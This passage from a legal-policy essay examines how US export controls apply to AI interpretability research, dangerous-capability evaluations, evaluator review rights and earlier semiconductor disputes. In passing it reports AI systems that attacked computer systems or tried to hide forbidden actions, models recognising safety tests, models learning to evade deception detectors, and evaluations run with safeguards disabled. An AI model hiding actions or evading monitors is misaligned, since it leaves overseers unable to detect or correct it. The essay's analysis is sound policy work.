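One commenter thought even this was too cautious, arguing that far fewer people worked on interpretability than on making models stronger, so anything that helped the smaller group was likely to improve the balance. In the discussion of H3, another commenter drew the opposite conclusion from similar numbers. They argued that a finding both groups can use will mostly help the larger one, especially if making models safe is the harder problem.

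Commenters also disagreed about whether interpretability research would remain harmless. One believed that it had done little for capability only because it was not yet good. This commenter argued that tools that let people understand a network well enough to rewrite it by hand would help with both safety and capability, and that nobody could tell in advance which findings would favour which. This is a serious objection to relying on the past record, but it is also a problem for export control, because if experts cannot sort the findings beforehand, a licensing officer probably can't either.

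Other commenters worried that secrecy would hold back interpretability tools, because software improves when thousands of people use it, complain and make small changes, which cannot happen inside a closed circle. One would have accepted capability arriving six months sooner if every developer had good tools for looking inside their models and used them. Another commenter preferred to keep ideas within a local group, because people who build stronger models would give the most prestige to whatever helped them.

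Current practice is closer to open publication. Researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities wrote a joint agenda for the field, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025). In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was giving up its aim of fully reverse-engineering models to work on more immediate safety problems. Neel Nanda, a member of the team, said in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that Anthropic's study of how Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises tests had influenced his thinking. Researchers at a competing company could learn from the study without access to Claude's weights.

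Anthropic even publishes preliminary results, which it asks readers to treat like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives two reasons why Anthropic's interpretability team has also turned toward present-day safety. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output is becoming a less reliable way to catch problems. The company also needs to find out why AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions in several incidents, and to explain the causes publicly.

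No major laboratory appears to have published a rule on which interpretability findings it delays or withholds. Readers cannot tell from the studies a company releases whether it kept its most useful findings for training its own models.

Safety is another reason to keep some tools private. If a developer rewards a model for passing a deception detector, the model may learn to deceive without setting it off. Critics raised this concern about Goodfire's methods in *Goodfire and training on interpretability*. Prasad and colleagues reduced the risk by running their reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, whose internal activity the trained model could not alter. Keeping a detector secret would stop other companies from training against it, but not the company that owns it.

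Detailed knowledge of a model's internals can also help people weaken its safeguards, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability research does not yet offer enough protection against misuse.

The best reply to all these worries is that interpretability results are often wrong or incomplete, and outsiders need to see them to find the errors and gaps. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues describe two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study showed that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much for the results to be compared. Nobody could have resolved the conflict if either team had kept its work secret.

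Researchers often test their tools on models they have trained to have a known quirk, to see whether the tools can find it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports tests of four techniques on 61 such models. How easily the tools found a quirk depended heavily on how the researchers had trained it into the model, even when the models displayed it equally strongly. More realistic training seemed to make quirks harder to find, with one exception. Overall, the tools were of limited use and depended on extra help, such as a reference model for comparison.

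A company could therefore truthfully report that its tool found every hidden fault in its test models, though the tool might still miss one in a real product. To judge the claim, outsiders would need to know how the company made the test models. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues more broadly that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on judgements that outsiders cannot examine. Publishing papers only partly solves this, because most interpretability methods also require the model's weights. An outsider can check a paper's reasoning about Claude but usually has to repeat the experiment on an open model.

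### Three studies under the export rules

The research exclusion matters only for information that would otherwise be subject to the EAR. A finding that only explains why a model prefers one answer to another may not count as "technology", because nobody needs it to build or run the model. In that case, it would be outside the EAR even if the laboratory kept it secret. The training methods in *Qwen-Scope* are more likely to count as technology, because a developer could follow them to make a model. Findings that are more useful for building models are therefore more likely to need the exclusion.

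Suppose a university group with an ordinary research grant studies an open-weight Qwen model. It trains a sparse autoencoder, finds the features that accompany false answers and plans to post the tool, the code and a paper. Because the weights are already public and the group is free to publish everything it learns, its findings are outside the EAR from the start. A Chinese student can do the work, and a co-author in Beijing can have the tool before the paper appears. If the group discovers a way around a safeguard and decides to withhold the details, they may become subject to the EAR while the rest of the paper stays exempt.

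A laboratory that studies its own closed model is in a more complicated position. Suppose its researchers find the mechanism the model uses to recognise a safety test. The company publishes a paper about the mechanism but keeps private the dictionary of features and a change to training that fixed the problem. The paper is outside the EAR even though it contains facts about secret weights, and publishing it does not change the status of the weights. The dictionary and the training change are subject to the EAR if they count as technology or software, though at present they would seldom need a licence.

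It is less clear whether findings are exempt before publication. Companies usually read a draft before deciding what to keep secret, and research would lose the exclusion if a sponsor did this. A company that pays for its own research is not quite a sponsor, but the exclusion still requires that its researchers be free to publish, so the same reasoning probably applies. Their findings would then be subject to the EAR until the company cleared them for publication. The company would have a better claim to the exclusion if it listed its secrets in advance, such as the weights and the training data, and let the team publish anything else.

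Suppose the company lets a university group study the closed model under a confidentiality agreement. If the company can veto the paper, the findings do not qualify, even if it never uses the veto. If the company may only check that the paper does not accidentally disclose information it gave the group, the findings can qualify.

In interpretability research, it is hard to tell which information the company gave the group. The company supplied the weights, which already contained the mechanism, so its lawyers could argue that any description of the mechanism discloses a company secret. The researchers could answer that the company did not know about the mechanism until they found it. The researchers' reading is more natural, because otherwise a company could treat every discovery about its model as its own information. Their case would be weaker for an appendix of long records of the model's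 internal activity, since those come almost directly from the weights. A well-drafted agreement would specify which numbers the researchers may publish.

The agreement might also delay publication for ninety days while the company fixes a fault. Because the delay would not be meant to protect a patent, the findings might be subject to the EAR until it ended.

The closed weights would stay subject to the EAR, so under a new control a foreign member of the group might need a licence to handle them. The company could avoid this by running the group's experiments on its own computers and sending back only the results, but the group would then have to trust the company to run them correctly.

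## Whether dangerous-capability evaluations can stay exempt

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model will give harmful help, so they sometimes produce information that a weapons maker could use directly. Interpretability research seldom does. When a model does give harmful help during an evaluation, export law may control the answer the testers receive.

### What an evaluation produces

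An evaluation produces a score, a method, a set of questions and the model's answers, and each has a different legal status. If a laboratory asks a model a hundred questions about growing a dangerous virus and the model answers sixty correctly, the score is 60 percent.

Readers can learn from the score of sixty per cent that the model may be dangerous, but not how to grow anything. Nobody needs the score to produce the virus or run the model, so it is probably not "technology" under the EAR. If so, the laboratory could share the score with foreign colleagues even without publishing it.

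The method covers how the testers phrased their requests, which tools they gave the model and how they graded its answers. The code that runs the test is software, so it is subject to the EAR unless the laboratory has published it or intends to, but it would rarely need a licence. Some methods are more sensitive because testers often remove a model's safeguards to see what it can do without them, and instructions for doing that would also help anyone else who had the weights.

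Evaluation questions can reveal hazardous details, especially when paired with their answers. Someone who reads why a virus culture failed and how to prevent the failure has learned part of the procedure. The Commerce Control List covers technology for producing many pathogens, so exporting a private set of such questions could require a licence.

The model's answers are the hardest part of an evaluation to exempt. BIS excludes research results from the EAR only if the researchers intend to publish them, and a responsible laboratory usually plans from the start to withhold the most dangerous answers. If those answers contain technology, they are subject to the EAR for as long as the laboratory withholds them, whether for safety or profit. The laboratory could therefore publish an exempt paper about the test and still need a licence to show the withheld answers to a Chinese member of its own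 team.

### When a model's answer is controlled information

Under both the EAR and the ITAR, the status of technical information depends on what it contains, not on whether an engineer or a model wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* makes this argument and supports it with a test its authors ran at the Law Reform Institute.

The testers worked with an expert who had previously analysed for the State Department whether items fell under the ITAR. They asked publicly available models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about several categories of military equipment on the US Munitions List. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category. The testers did not try to get around the models' safeguards, so a determined user could probably have obtained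 more.

The authors described the test as a proof of concept, not a measure of how often models produce such information, and they did not build anything to check that the answers were correct. Accuracy matters to the legal claim because technical data is information needed to design, make or use a weapon, and a design that doesn't work is not needed for any of these. The result also relies on an expert's opinion instead of a State Department ruling, and the article does not explain how the expert ruled out information that was already public.

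The institute kept the tested categories secret to avoid giving readers a guide to evading the controls. It therefore published the result and an outline of the method but withheld the questions and answers. Outsiders cannot check its conclusion, but if the conclusion is right, posting the answers could have violated the ITAR.

Much of what a model writes repeats public material, which neither set of rules restricts. Just Security gives three reasons why this exemption will not cover every answer. A model may combine scattered facts into guidance that no single source contained. Some of its training data may not have been public in the legal sense, particularly under the ITAR, which recognises only certain routes into the public domain. And an answer to one user is not a publication, even if anyone could have asked the same question. Lexpert's *The anatomy of AI export-controlled projects*,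 a Canadian legal commentary, adds that a model trained on controlled documents may repeat them.

The argument about combining public facts matters most for evaluations, because testers want to know whether a model can do more than a search engine. It is also fairly strong. An engineer who works out an unpublished weapon design from public textbooks has created technical data, and it would be odd to treat the same design differently because a model worked it out.

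Classifying the answers would be slow because an expert may need hours to compare one technical answer with the regulations. The result can also depend on the recipient's nationality. At two hours per answer, reviewing a test that produced 2,000 answers would take one person about two years. Instead of classifying each answer, Just Security recommends that AI companies adopt the technology control plans that universities and defence contractors already use, which restrict access, log who sees what and screen staff. Evaluators especially need such plans because they often work with models that have no safeguards.

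The article also argues that a developer is the exporter when its hosted model gives controlled information to a foreign user, since the developer decides who gets access. This argument does not depend on treating all hosted access as an export. Civil penalties do not require intent, so being tricked by a user would not automatically excuse the developer. An outside tester in London who deliberately provoked such an answer might therefore put an American company in breach, giving it a reason to restrict foreign testers.

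An evaluator outside a university also could not use the ITAR's research exclusion for a weapons-related answer, even if it intended to publish.

### What test makers publish and hold back

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released 3,668 multiple-choice questions as an indirect measure of what a model knows about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. To avoid releasing sensitive or export-controlled information, they divided knowledge into three levels and took their questions from the middle one, which covers knowledge closely related to an attack or a step toward one. The level below was ordinary science, and the level above was information that would directly help an attacker. Specialists then reviewed the questions, and the team removed those that still seemed too sensitive.

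The filtering made the benchmark safe enough to publish, but also made high scores hard to interpret. A model that cannot answer the easier, related questions probably cannot help with an attack, but one that answers them all may or may not know the dangerous step that the filtering removed. In 2024, GPT-4 already answered about four-fifths of the biology questions correctly, which left little room to distinguish stronger models.

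If the project was fundamental research, the filter also had the strange effect of making any technology in the sensitive questions subject to the EAR. That technology was exempt while the team meant to publish it and lost the exemption once the team decided not to, just as a model's weights do when they are withheld.

Researchers have usually kept the questions in harder biology tests private. For the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting and colleagues wrote 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, many with images. They published the scores but not the full question set. Specialists averaged about 22 per cent on questions chosen to match their expertise, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 per cent. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), from the British government's AI Security Institute, also compared models with trained scientists in chemistry and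 biology without printing the questions.

Developers of cyber tests have been more open. Zhang and colleagues released the 40 tasks in *Cybench* (2024), which they took from past hacking competitions. The organisers had built these puzzles to be hacked, so solving one does not give access to a real company's network. A question about growing a real virus has no harmless substitute, because the steps in the answer would work in any laboratory.

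Researchers also withhold questions to keep a test valid. If a developer trains a model on published questions, the model can score well because it has memorized the answers. This reason is purely scientific, but section 734.8 has no exception for it. A private question set is not intended for publication, and any technology in it is subject to the EAR. This problem would not arise if the researchers planned to release the questions when they retired the test, because a delay does not by itself end the exemption.

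### Nuclear information

Nuclear information falls under a different rule. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about designing or making nuclear weapons, producing the special nuclear material they need, or using that material to generate energy is "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified it or removed it from that category. No official has to classify it first, so lawyers often call it "born secret". The Energy Department's regulations have extended this rule to data that private people generate without a government contract.

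If a model's answer about warhead design were correct and still secret, it could therefore be Restricted Data as soon as the model wrote it. Neither of the EAR's exclusions would help, because a different statute makes the information secret. The testers' plan to publish would not matter, and sharing the answer with an uncleared American could be as unlawful as sharing it with a foreigner. No appeals court has settled whether the government can enforce this rule against private people who work out the information from public sources.

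Ordinary civil nuclear technology is less restricted. The Energy Department's rules on helping foreign nuclear programmes, in 10 CFR Part 810, exempt public information and the results of fundamental research. A test of whether a model understands how a power reactor works could therefore be open, unlike a test of weapon design.

In its 2025 system card for the Claude 4 models, Anthropic wrote that it did not run its own nuclear and radiological evaluations. It relied on the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the nuclear arsenal, which gave the company only general measurements and guidance. Anthropic did not publish the results, not even the score, which is usually the easiest part of a biology evaluation to release.

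### A developer's right to review the report

Outside evaluators often need information that only the developer has, and the developer usually wants to read their report before it is published. The findings can stay exempt if the developer checks the report only for proprietary information it supplied, but they can lose the exemption if the developer has a broader right to control publication.

An evaluation may also not count as research if a developer hires a laboratory only to test its model. The University of California warns its staff that a service or confidentiality agreement involving controlled technology can require a licence, even when it accompanies fundamental research.

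METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has worked under terms that give companies varying control over what it publishes. In a pilot study of several companies, METR sent them a draft a week before publication as notice, not for their approval, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In September, METR drafted a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text (METR, 2026). In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto the review entirely.

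Anthropic did not use its veto, redact anything or cause METR to change a conclusion. That probably makes no legal difference, because METR was not free to publish until Anthropic approved the review. Until then, any technology in METR's unpublished findings would have been subject to the EAR.

METR obtained better terms for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Automated AI research is one of the four dangers for which Amodei wants mandatory outside tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, did the work of roughly two and a half full-time employees, and interviewed staff about fifteen times. The team also reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power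 and staff use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR reported that it had freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

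Section 734.8 does not clearly cover this arrangement, because it allows review by a "sponsor" and METR took no payment from Anthropic. METR says donations fund its work, although AI companies also provide access and free tokens, the units in which they measure and charge for model use. If free tokens do not make Anthropic a sponsor, the exception for a sponsor's review does not literally apply. METR could then be in a weaker legal position than an evaluator that took Anthropic's money, which is hard to justify.

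An older version of the rule suggests a more sensible reading. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a provision on corporate research let a company check for "proprietary information provided by the company to the researchers". The provision did not mention a sponsor. It applied to a company's own researchers, so it would not have covered METR directly, but its purpose of letting the company protect the information it provided while researchers publish their findings fits METR's case just as well.

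A more serious problem is that "any non-public information" covers more than what Anthropic supplied. Suppose the company gives an evaluator two hundred unpublished benchmark scores, and the evaluator calculates from them that progress has doubled. Removing the scores protects the company's information, but removing the calculation suppresses the evaluator's own result, unless a reader could use it to work out the scores. Anthropic's redaction right was broad enough to cover both, so METR's unpublished results could fail the test even if Anthropic only ever removed its own data.

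METR's access makes it difficult to separate its findings from the information Anthropic gave it. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to test the unreleased models itself, and instead relied on Anthropic's records and staff. Nearly everything METR learned therefore came from Anthropic. An evaluator that runs its own experiments produces new evidence, although a developer could argue that every answer comes from a model it supplied.

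Anthropic did allow some unflattering findings. Its public report in August said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and said that calling the result roughly two would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by July, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

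The assessment stopped being subject to the EAR when METR published it. Only the redacted material and METR's private working papers could still be covered, and only where they contain technology. A method for training models more cheaply probably counts as technology, but a poll of employees probably does not. Neither would usually need a licence today. If BIS began to control training methods, however, METR could need licences before its foreign staff saw Anthropic's methods. Even a perfectly drafted contract would not prevent this, because information that a developer supplies stays controlled when someone uses it for research. Better contract terms protect only what the evaluator discovers.

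Developers withhold evidence mainly to keep it from other laboratories, rather than from terrorists. In March 2026, METR (2026) examined five redactions in another Anthropic risk report. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR thought that publishing the five passages would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk. In November the missing evidence mattered much more. Brinsa reported that METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

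That defence is partly commercial, but someone who fears a race between AI companies could also see it as a safety argument. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them if the report would not have been released otherwise. He suggested that Congress subpoena the full version. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents deep access for evaluators as a substitute for publishing everything. Under the EAR, though, private access does not count as publication.

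In December 2026, the AI Security Institute had more of its own evidence to publish because it had built the test itself. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute disclosed that it had tested them with their cyber safeguards disabled. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute also reported that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error had given GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. That model succeeded in all twelve attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

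Readers can learn a lot about how strong this evidence is without learning how to attack a network. A complete record of a successful run would be more sensitive if the model had used an unknown flaw in real software. The US control list includes technology for developing "intrusion software", but the entry excludes information exchanged to report or fix a flaw. An American evaluator could therefore send the details to the software's maker without a licence under that entry, but might need one to give the same record to a foreign researcher who only wanted to study the model.

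The institute is British, and the EAR's provision on voluntary government review mentions only the US government. An American researcher who let the institute decide whether to publish their joint findings could therefore lose the exclusion, but could keep it after a similar voluntary review by the US government.

### The Dutch influenza case

Courts have very rarely considered whether a scientist needs an export licence to publish, and the best-known case concerns the H5N1 bird flu virus. In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, altered the virus until it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. He wanted to publish the results in the American journal *Science*, partly so that health authorities could watch for the same mutations in nature.

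A US biosecurity advisory board first recommended leaving key details out of the paper. In March 2012 it approved a revised version by twelve votes to six. The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send the manuscript to the United States, because European rules covered technology for producing the virus. He applied under protest and received the licence in April, and *Science* published the paper in June.

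Erasmus went to court to establish that it had not needed a licence. It relied on the two European exemptions, for basic scientific research and for information in the public domain. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem rejected both arguments. The court thought exemptions from rules against the spread of weapons should be narrow. In the court's view, Fouchier's work was more than basic research because it had a practical aim. It also reasoned that his results were not in the public domain, even though his methods were, because he had made new choices in combining those methods.

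In July 2015 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal set that judgment aside on procedural grounds. Fouchier had received his licence, and the court held, in essence, that Erasmus no longer had a decision to challenge. It did not decide whether the work was basic research, whether the manuscript was already in the public domain, or whether scientists need a licence to submit such papers. The Haarlem court's reasoning therefore has no force as precedent, though the appeal court did not reject it.

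That reasoning would be bad for evaluators in Europe. Most dangerous-capability evaluations have a practical aim, such as deciding whether a model is safe to release, so they would not count as basic research. If a model combined public facts in a new way, the result would not be in the public domain, for much the same reason that Just Security gives under American law. Researchers who wanted to publish a hazardous answer could then need a licence to send the manuscript abroad, although a score alone would still contain no controlled technology.

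If Fouchier had done the same work at an American university without restrictions on publication, the EAR would have exempted the manuscript because he intended to publish it. He would have lost the exemption for any details he agreed to withhold from the paper and share only with approved scientists. Sending those details to a foreign health laboratory could then have required a licence.

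## What the control of semiconductor research suggests

In the early 1980s, American officials applied export rules to conferences, visiting scholars and papers, mostly in microelectronics and optics, to try to make scientists get licences before sharing unclassified work. The fundamental research exclusion grew out of the resulting dispute. The government has since put much tighter controls on advanced chips and on the machines and know-how for making them, but it has not restricted published chip research. Whether AI should be treated the same way depends on why this arrangement suited chips.

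### Conferences, chips and the universities' protest

In February 1980, the Commerce Department told the American Vacuum Society that it needed an export licence to admit scientists from Communist countries to a conference on magnetic bubble memory, a way of storing computer data. The society had to withdraw several invitations, according to the magazine Physics Today. That autumn, FBI agents questioned the organisers of another of its meetings. At the time, Commerce counted a conference as open only if anyone could attend and the material was in print or soon would be. The second meeting went ahead because the society planned to publish the proceedings.

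The society asked the government to exempt any talk at a meeting open to the public. It argued that companies rarely reveal detailed manufacturing methods at conferences, for commercial reasons, and that any other useful information would soon appear in print. Section 734.7 now covers material that speakers distribute freely at such meetings, whether or not anyone publishes the proceedings.

A larger dispute concerned the Pentagon's Very High Speed Integrated Circuits programme (VHSIC), which paid for research on faster military chips. The Defense Advisory Group on Electron Devices' *DoD Silicon Investment Strategy* (1992) called it a billion-dollar programme. Congress had directed that the work be treated as sensitive enough to control under the ITAR. On 12 December 1980, the programme's director, Larry Sumney, told contractors in a memo that papers on "process or utilization technology"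 needed review before publication. Basic research was generally free of controls, but he wrote that the programme office preferred to have only US citizens work on it. *Physics Today* reported that about a third of that year's new physics graduate students were not US citizens.

The presidents of Stanford, Caltech, MIT, Cornell and the University of California protested to three cabinet secretaries in February 1981. Their letter appears in the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), known as the Corson report. The presidents warned that under the new reading of the rules, a professor could not lecture on some subjects with foreign students in the room. They also rejected the memo's distinction between basic research and device design or fabrication, arguing that no useful engineering course could separate them. They wrote that the only realistic way to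 contain the research was to classify all of it, which they thought would defeat the purpose because most university scientists would change fields first.

Sumney replied that the publication limits did not affect universities, since all their VHSIC work so far counted as basic research. He added that academics already kept secrets when they consulted for industry and might one day have to do the same for the Pentagon.

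In August 1982, the Society of Photo-Optical Instrumentation Engineers met in San Diego to discuss laser communications and infrared optics. The night before, its officers received a telegram from Commerce warning that some talks might break export rules. Physics Today's *Stifling scientific communications to protect US technology* describes what happened next morning. Defense officials called speakers to a hotel room and asked whether the Pentagon had sponsored their work and whether they had clearance for their papers. One engineer recalled that nobody had actually asked for a withdrawal, but the thought of the penalties was enough. Speakers withdrew more than 150 of 626 papers. (A press article, *U.S. Effort to Protect Research May Kill It Off, Scientists Fear*, gave lower figures of more than 90 out of some 500.)

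Most of the withdrawn papers came from government employees or Pentagon-funded projects, so officials could have reviewed them months earlier. Many of the papers later seemed likely to be cleared for the published proceedings. At a New Orleans conference the following February, an Army scientist withdrew a paper on fibre optics for missiles after the Army labelled it "sensitive", and the other speakers in the session also withdrew. In the exhibition hall, Hughes Aircraft displayed its own fibre-optic guidance system, which might have suited an antitank missile.

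### The Corson report's four tests

Corson's panel had finished its deliberations before the San Diego meeting. All nineteen members had security clearance, and six received briefings at the highest level. The panel concluded that the Soviet Union was obtaining a great deal of American technology and that some of the losses had damaged national security. But the National Academies reported that officials showed the panel no documented case of serious loss that resulted directly from open scientific communication. Soviet agencies gained more by buying equipment legally, spying, trading illegally or going through third countries.

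*What price security*, Corson's 1983 article about the study, reproduced a CIA table of Soviet acquisitions. In microelectronics, the Soviet Union had obtained complete industrial processes and manufacturing equipment, which together could have met all of its military needs for chips. It therefore had little need to reconstruct the technology from journal articles.

The panel explained the difference by separating scientific results from know-how. A paper may explain the physics of a chip, but a manufacturer also needs the "recipe", the practical steps that turn the physics into a working product. People usually learn this know-how by working alongside experts for a long time, rather than from a paper or a short conversation. The panel therefore worried more about a foreign visitor who joined a research team for months than about one who glanced at its equipment.

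The panel recommended no restrictions on any university research, basic or applied, unless it involved a technology that met all four of these tests:

- The technology is developing rapidly, and little time passes between basic science and application.
- It has identifiable direct military applications, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
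- The United States is the only source, or the other possible sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Research on monoclonal antibodies moved quickly but offered no significant military advantage, so it failed the third test. Aerodynamic design had military uses, but the science was mature and changed slowly. The panel's main example of research that might pass all four tests came from microelectronics, where National Academies researchers expected some campus work to merge directly into manufacturing.

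Even then, the panel did not want the government to apply the EAR or ITAR to university research it funded. If the work didn't warrant classification, a contract could keep nationals of certain countries off the project and give the funding agency sixty days to comment on a manuscript and request changes, but the agency could not order them.

AI research and model weights get mixed results on these tests. Most interpretability papers would probably fail the third, because they have produced only modest gains so far. A much cheaper way to train models could pass the first three, and would pass the fourth if no Chinese laboratory already had it. The weights of a leading closed model could also pass all four, but the weights of a model that only matched one already free to download from China could not.

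These results are only suggestive, because the panel wrote its tests for universities and concentrated on government-funded work. Corson wrote that much of the report applied equally to basic industrial research, but that the panel had not considered how to treat a multinational company with laboratories abroad. He thought this might be the most important question of all for many people. It matters for AI because private companies do much of the leading work, and there may be no government contract in which to put the panel's limited restrictions.

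### Why the directive took a simpler line

Officials found the grey area between open and classified research very hard to define. After San Diego, the White House set up an interagency group to specify which unclassified research needed controls. The group met up to three times a week and wrote seven drafts, but disbanded in February 1983 because none won full agreement.

Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's head of research, came to think that the grey area was unworkable. He wanted each agency to decide whether a project was classified when it awarded the money, and to leave unclassified projects alone. Physics Today's *Reagan issues order on science secrecy* recounts that he argued over the wording for most of a year with Richard Perle, a Pentagon official who favoured tighter controls. The presidents of Stanford, Caltech and MIT also warned that most universities could not accept a contract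 that let the government decide what they published. The Pentagon adopted DeLauer's approach in 1984. President Reagan made it national policy the next year in NSDD-189, which added the clause that still allowed restrictions under export law.

Lewis Branscomb, IBM's chief scientist, welcomed the directive but called that clause a second, more subtle "out". He argued in *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, published in Physics Today, that the policy in principle also covered open research in company laboratories. He said the next thing to watch was how Commerce redrafted its regulations. The present exclusion descends from those regulations.

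Commerce made DeLauer's line slightly less simple by providing that a university could lose the exclusion if it accepted specific security controls on an unclassified project. COGR and other academic groups objected that this contradicted NSDD-189. A version of the provision survives in section 734.8 and would apply to the panel's proposed limit on foreign participants. There is therefore still a grey area, but research usually falls into it because the researcher has signed a contract.

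### Huawei reviewers and an open chip standard

In May 2019, BIS put the Chinese company Huawei on the Entity List. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which publishes many of the leading journals on chips, then told its editors not to use Huawei employees as reviewers. Huawei's staff could still submit papers and attend conferences, but IEEE feared that showing them unpublished manuscripts might break the new restrictions. Chinese scientists protested, and one professor at Peking University resigned from IEEE editorial boards. On 2 June, after Commerce clarified the rules, IEEE allowed Huawei employees to review papers again.

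The ban lasted only days, and IEEE probably never needed it. Section 734.7 already let authors who intended to make their work public send manuscripts to foreign reviewers. As in San Diego, people gave up lawful exchanges because they feared penalties and were unsure of the rules. An AI conference could easily make the same mistake if BIS listed a large Chinese laboratory, even if the exclusion covered the laboratory's papers.

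RISC-V raised a harder problem because it is meant for practical use. It is an instruction set, the list of basic commands that a processor must carry out. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began it in 2010, and anyone may design a chip around it without paying for a licence. The organisation that maintains the standard moved its legal registration from the United States to Switzerland in 2020, after some members worried about American trade restrictions.

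In 2023, several members of Congress from both parties said that China was using RISC-V to get around chip controls. Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wanted to require Americans to get a licence before working on RISC-V with Chinese organisations. The Commerce Department told lawmakers in April 2024 that it was reviewing the risks but also had to avoid harming American companies in international work on the standard.

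McCaul's proposal targeted collaboration because the standard was already public. Controlling the text would have required BIS to change the published exclusion, and China would have kept its copies. A similar rule for AI could restrict Americans from helping a Chinese company improve an open-weight model without restricting the weights already posted. This would be less disruptive than requiring a licence to publish, but American developers would lose influence over a project that could continue without them, and BIS would need to distinguish helping the company from answering a question on a public forum.

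Leaving the RISC-V standard open is also less risky than it might seem, because a company that downloads it still has to design a processor and find a factory to make it. The United States can restrict both the design software and the factory's machines.

### The 2024 transistor controls

In September 2024, BIS added a control on technology for developing or producing chips with gate-all-around transistors. A transistor is a tiny switch with a gate that turns the current on and off. In the newest designs, the gate surrounds the channel that carries the current, so less current leaks when the switch is off.

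The new entry, ECCN 3E905, expressly includes "process recipes", the conditions and settings for a particular manufacturing step. These are close to the know-how that the Corson panel thought most worth protecting. BIS also created a licence exception for countries that had adopted equivalent controls. The panel's fourth test similarly took account of whether friendly countries had secure systems of their own. The exclusions for fundamental research and published information still applied, so a university could continue to publish work on the transistors even though a manufacturer's secret recipe was subject to the new licence requirement.

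A strict deemed-export rule could have forced American chip companies to take Chinese engineers off projects immediately. BIS instead issued a general licence covering foreign employees and contractors who already worked for a company when the rule appeared. The company could keep sharing the technology with them, but would need licences to share it with new staff from China and certain other countries. For quantum technology in the same rule, BIS allowed releases to foreign staff but required companies and universities to report some of these releases. COGR was responding to this arrangement when it objected to a separate policy for quantum research.

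The treatment of existing staff was a compromise. A Chinese engineer hired in August could know as much as one hired in October, so the hiring date was no guide to risk. But the compromise avoided an immediate loss of skilled people and still let BIS examine new appointments. A few months later, BIS went further for model weights and exempted foreign employees from 4E091 altogether, though Commerce's 2026 letter to Anthropic initially gave them no exemption. If the government controls secret training methods in future, it could follow the 2024 rule to avoid stopping a laboratory's work immediately.

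### The November 2026 rule

By 2026, Chinese companies could avoid some chip controls by renting computing power in other countries. Concern about foreign access to computing power dates back to at least 1985, when the White House and Pentagon had several groups working on foreign citizens' access to American supercomputers (Physics Today, 1985). When BIS (2026) announced its new rule, it said it wanted to bring protections for remote access closer to the existing controls on shipping chips.

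The rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement also applies when the chips' owner later changes how it uses them, and linked data centres can count as one. The law firm Wiley observed in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS had considerably narrowed the effect of its earlier position that cloud computing is outside the EAR, without entirely abandoning it.

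BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's rating is roughly the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

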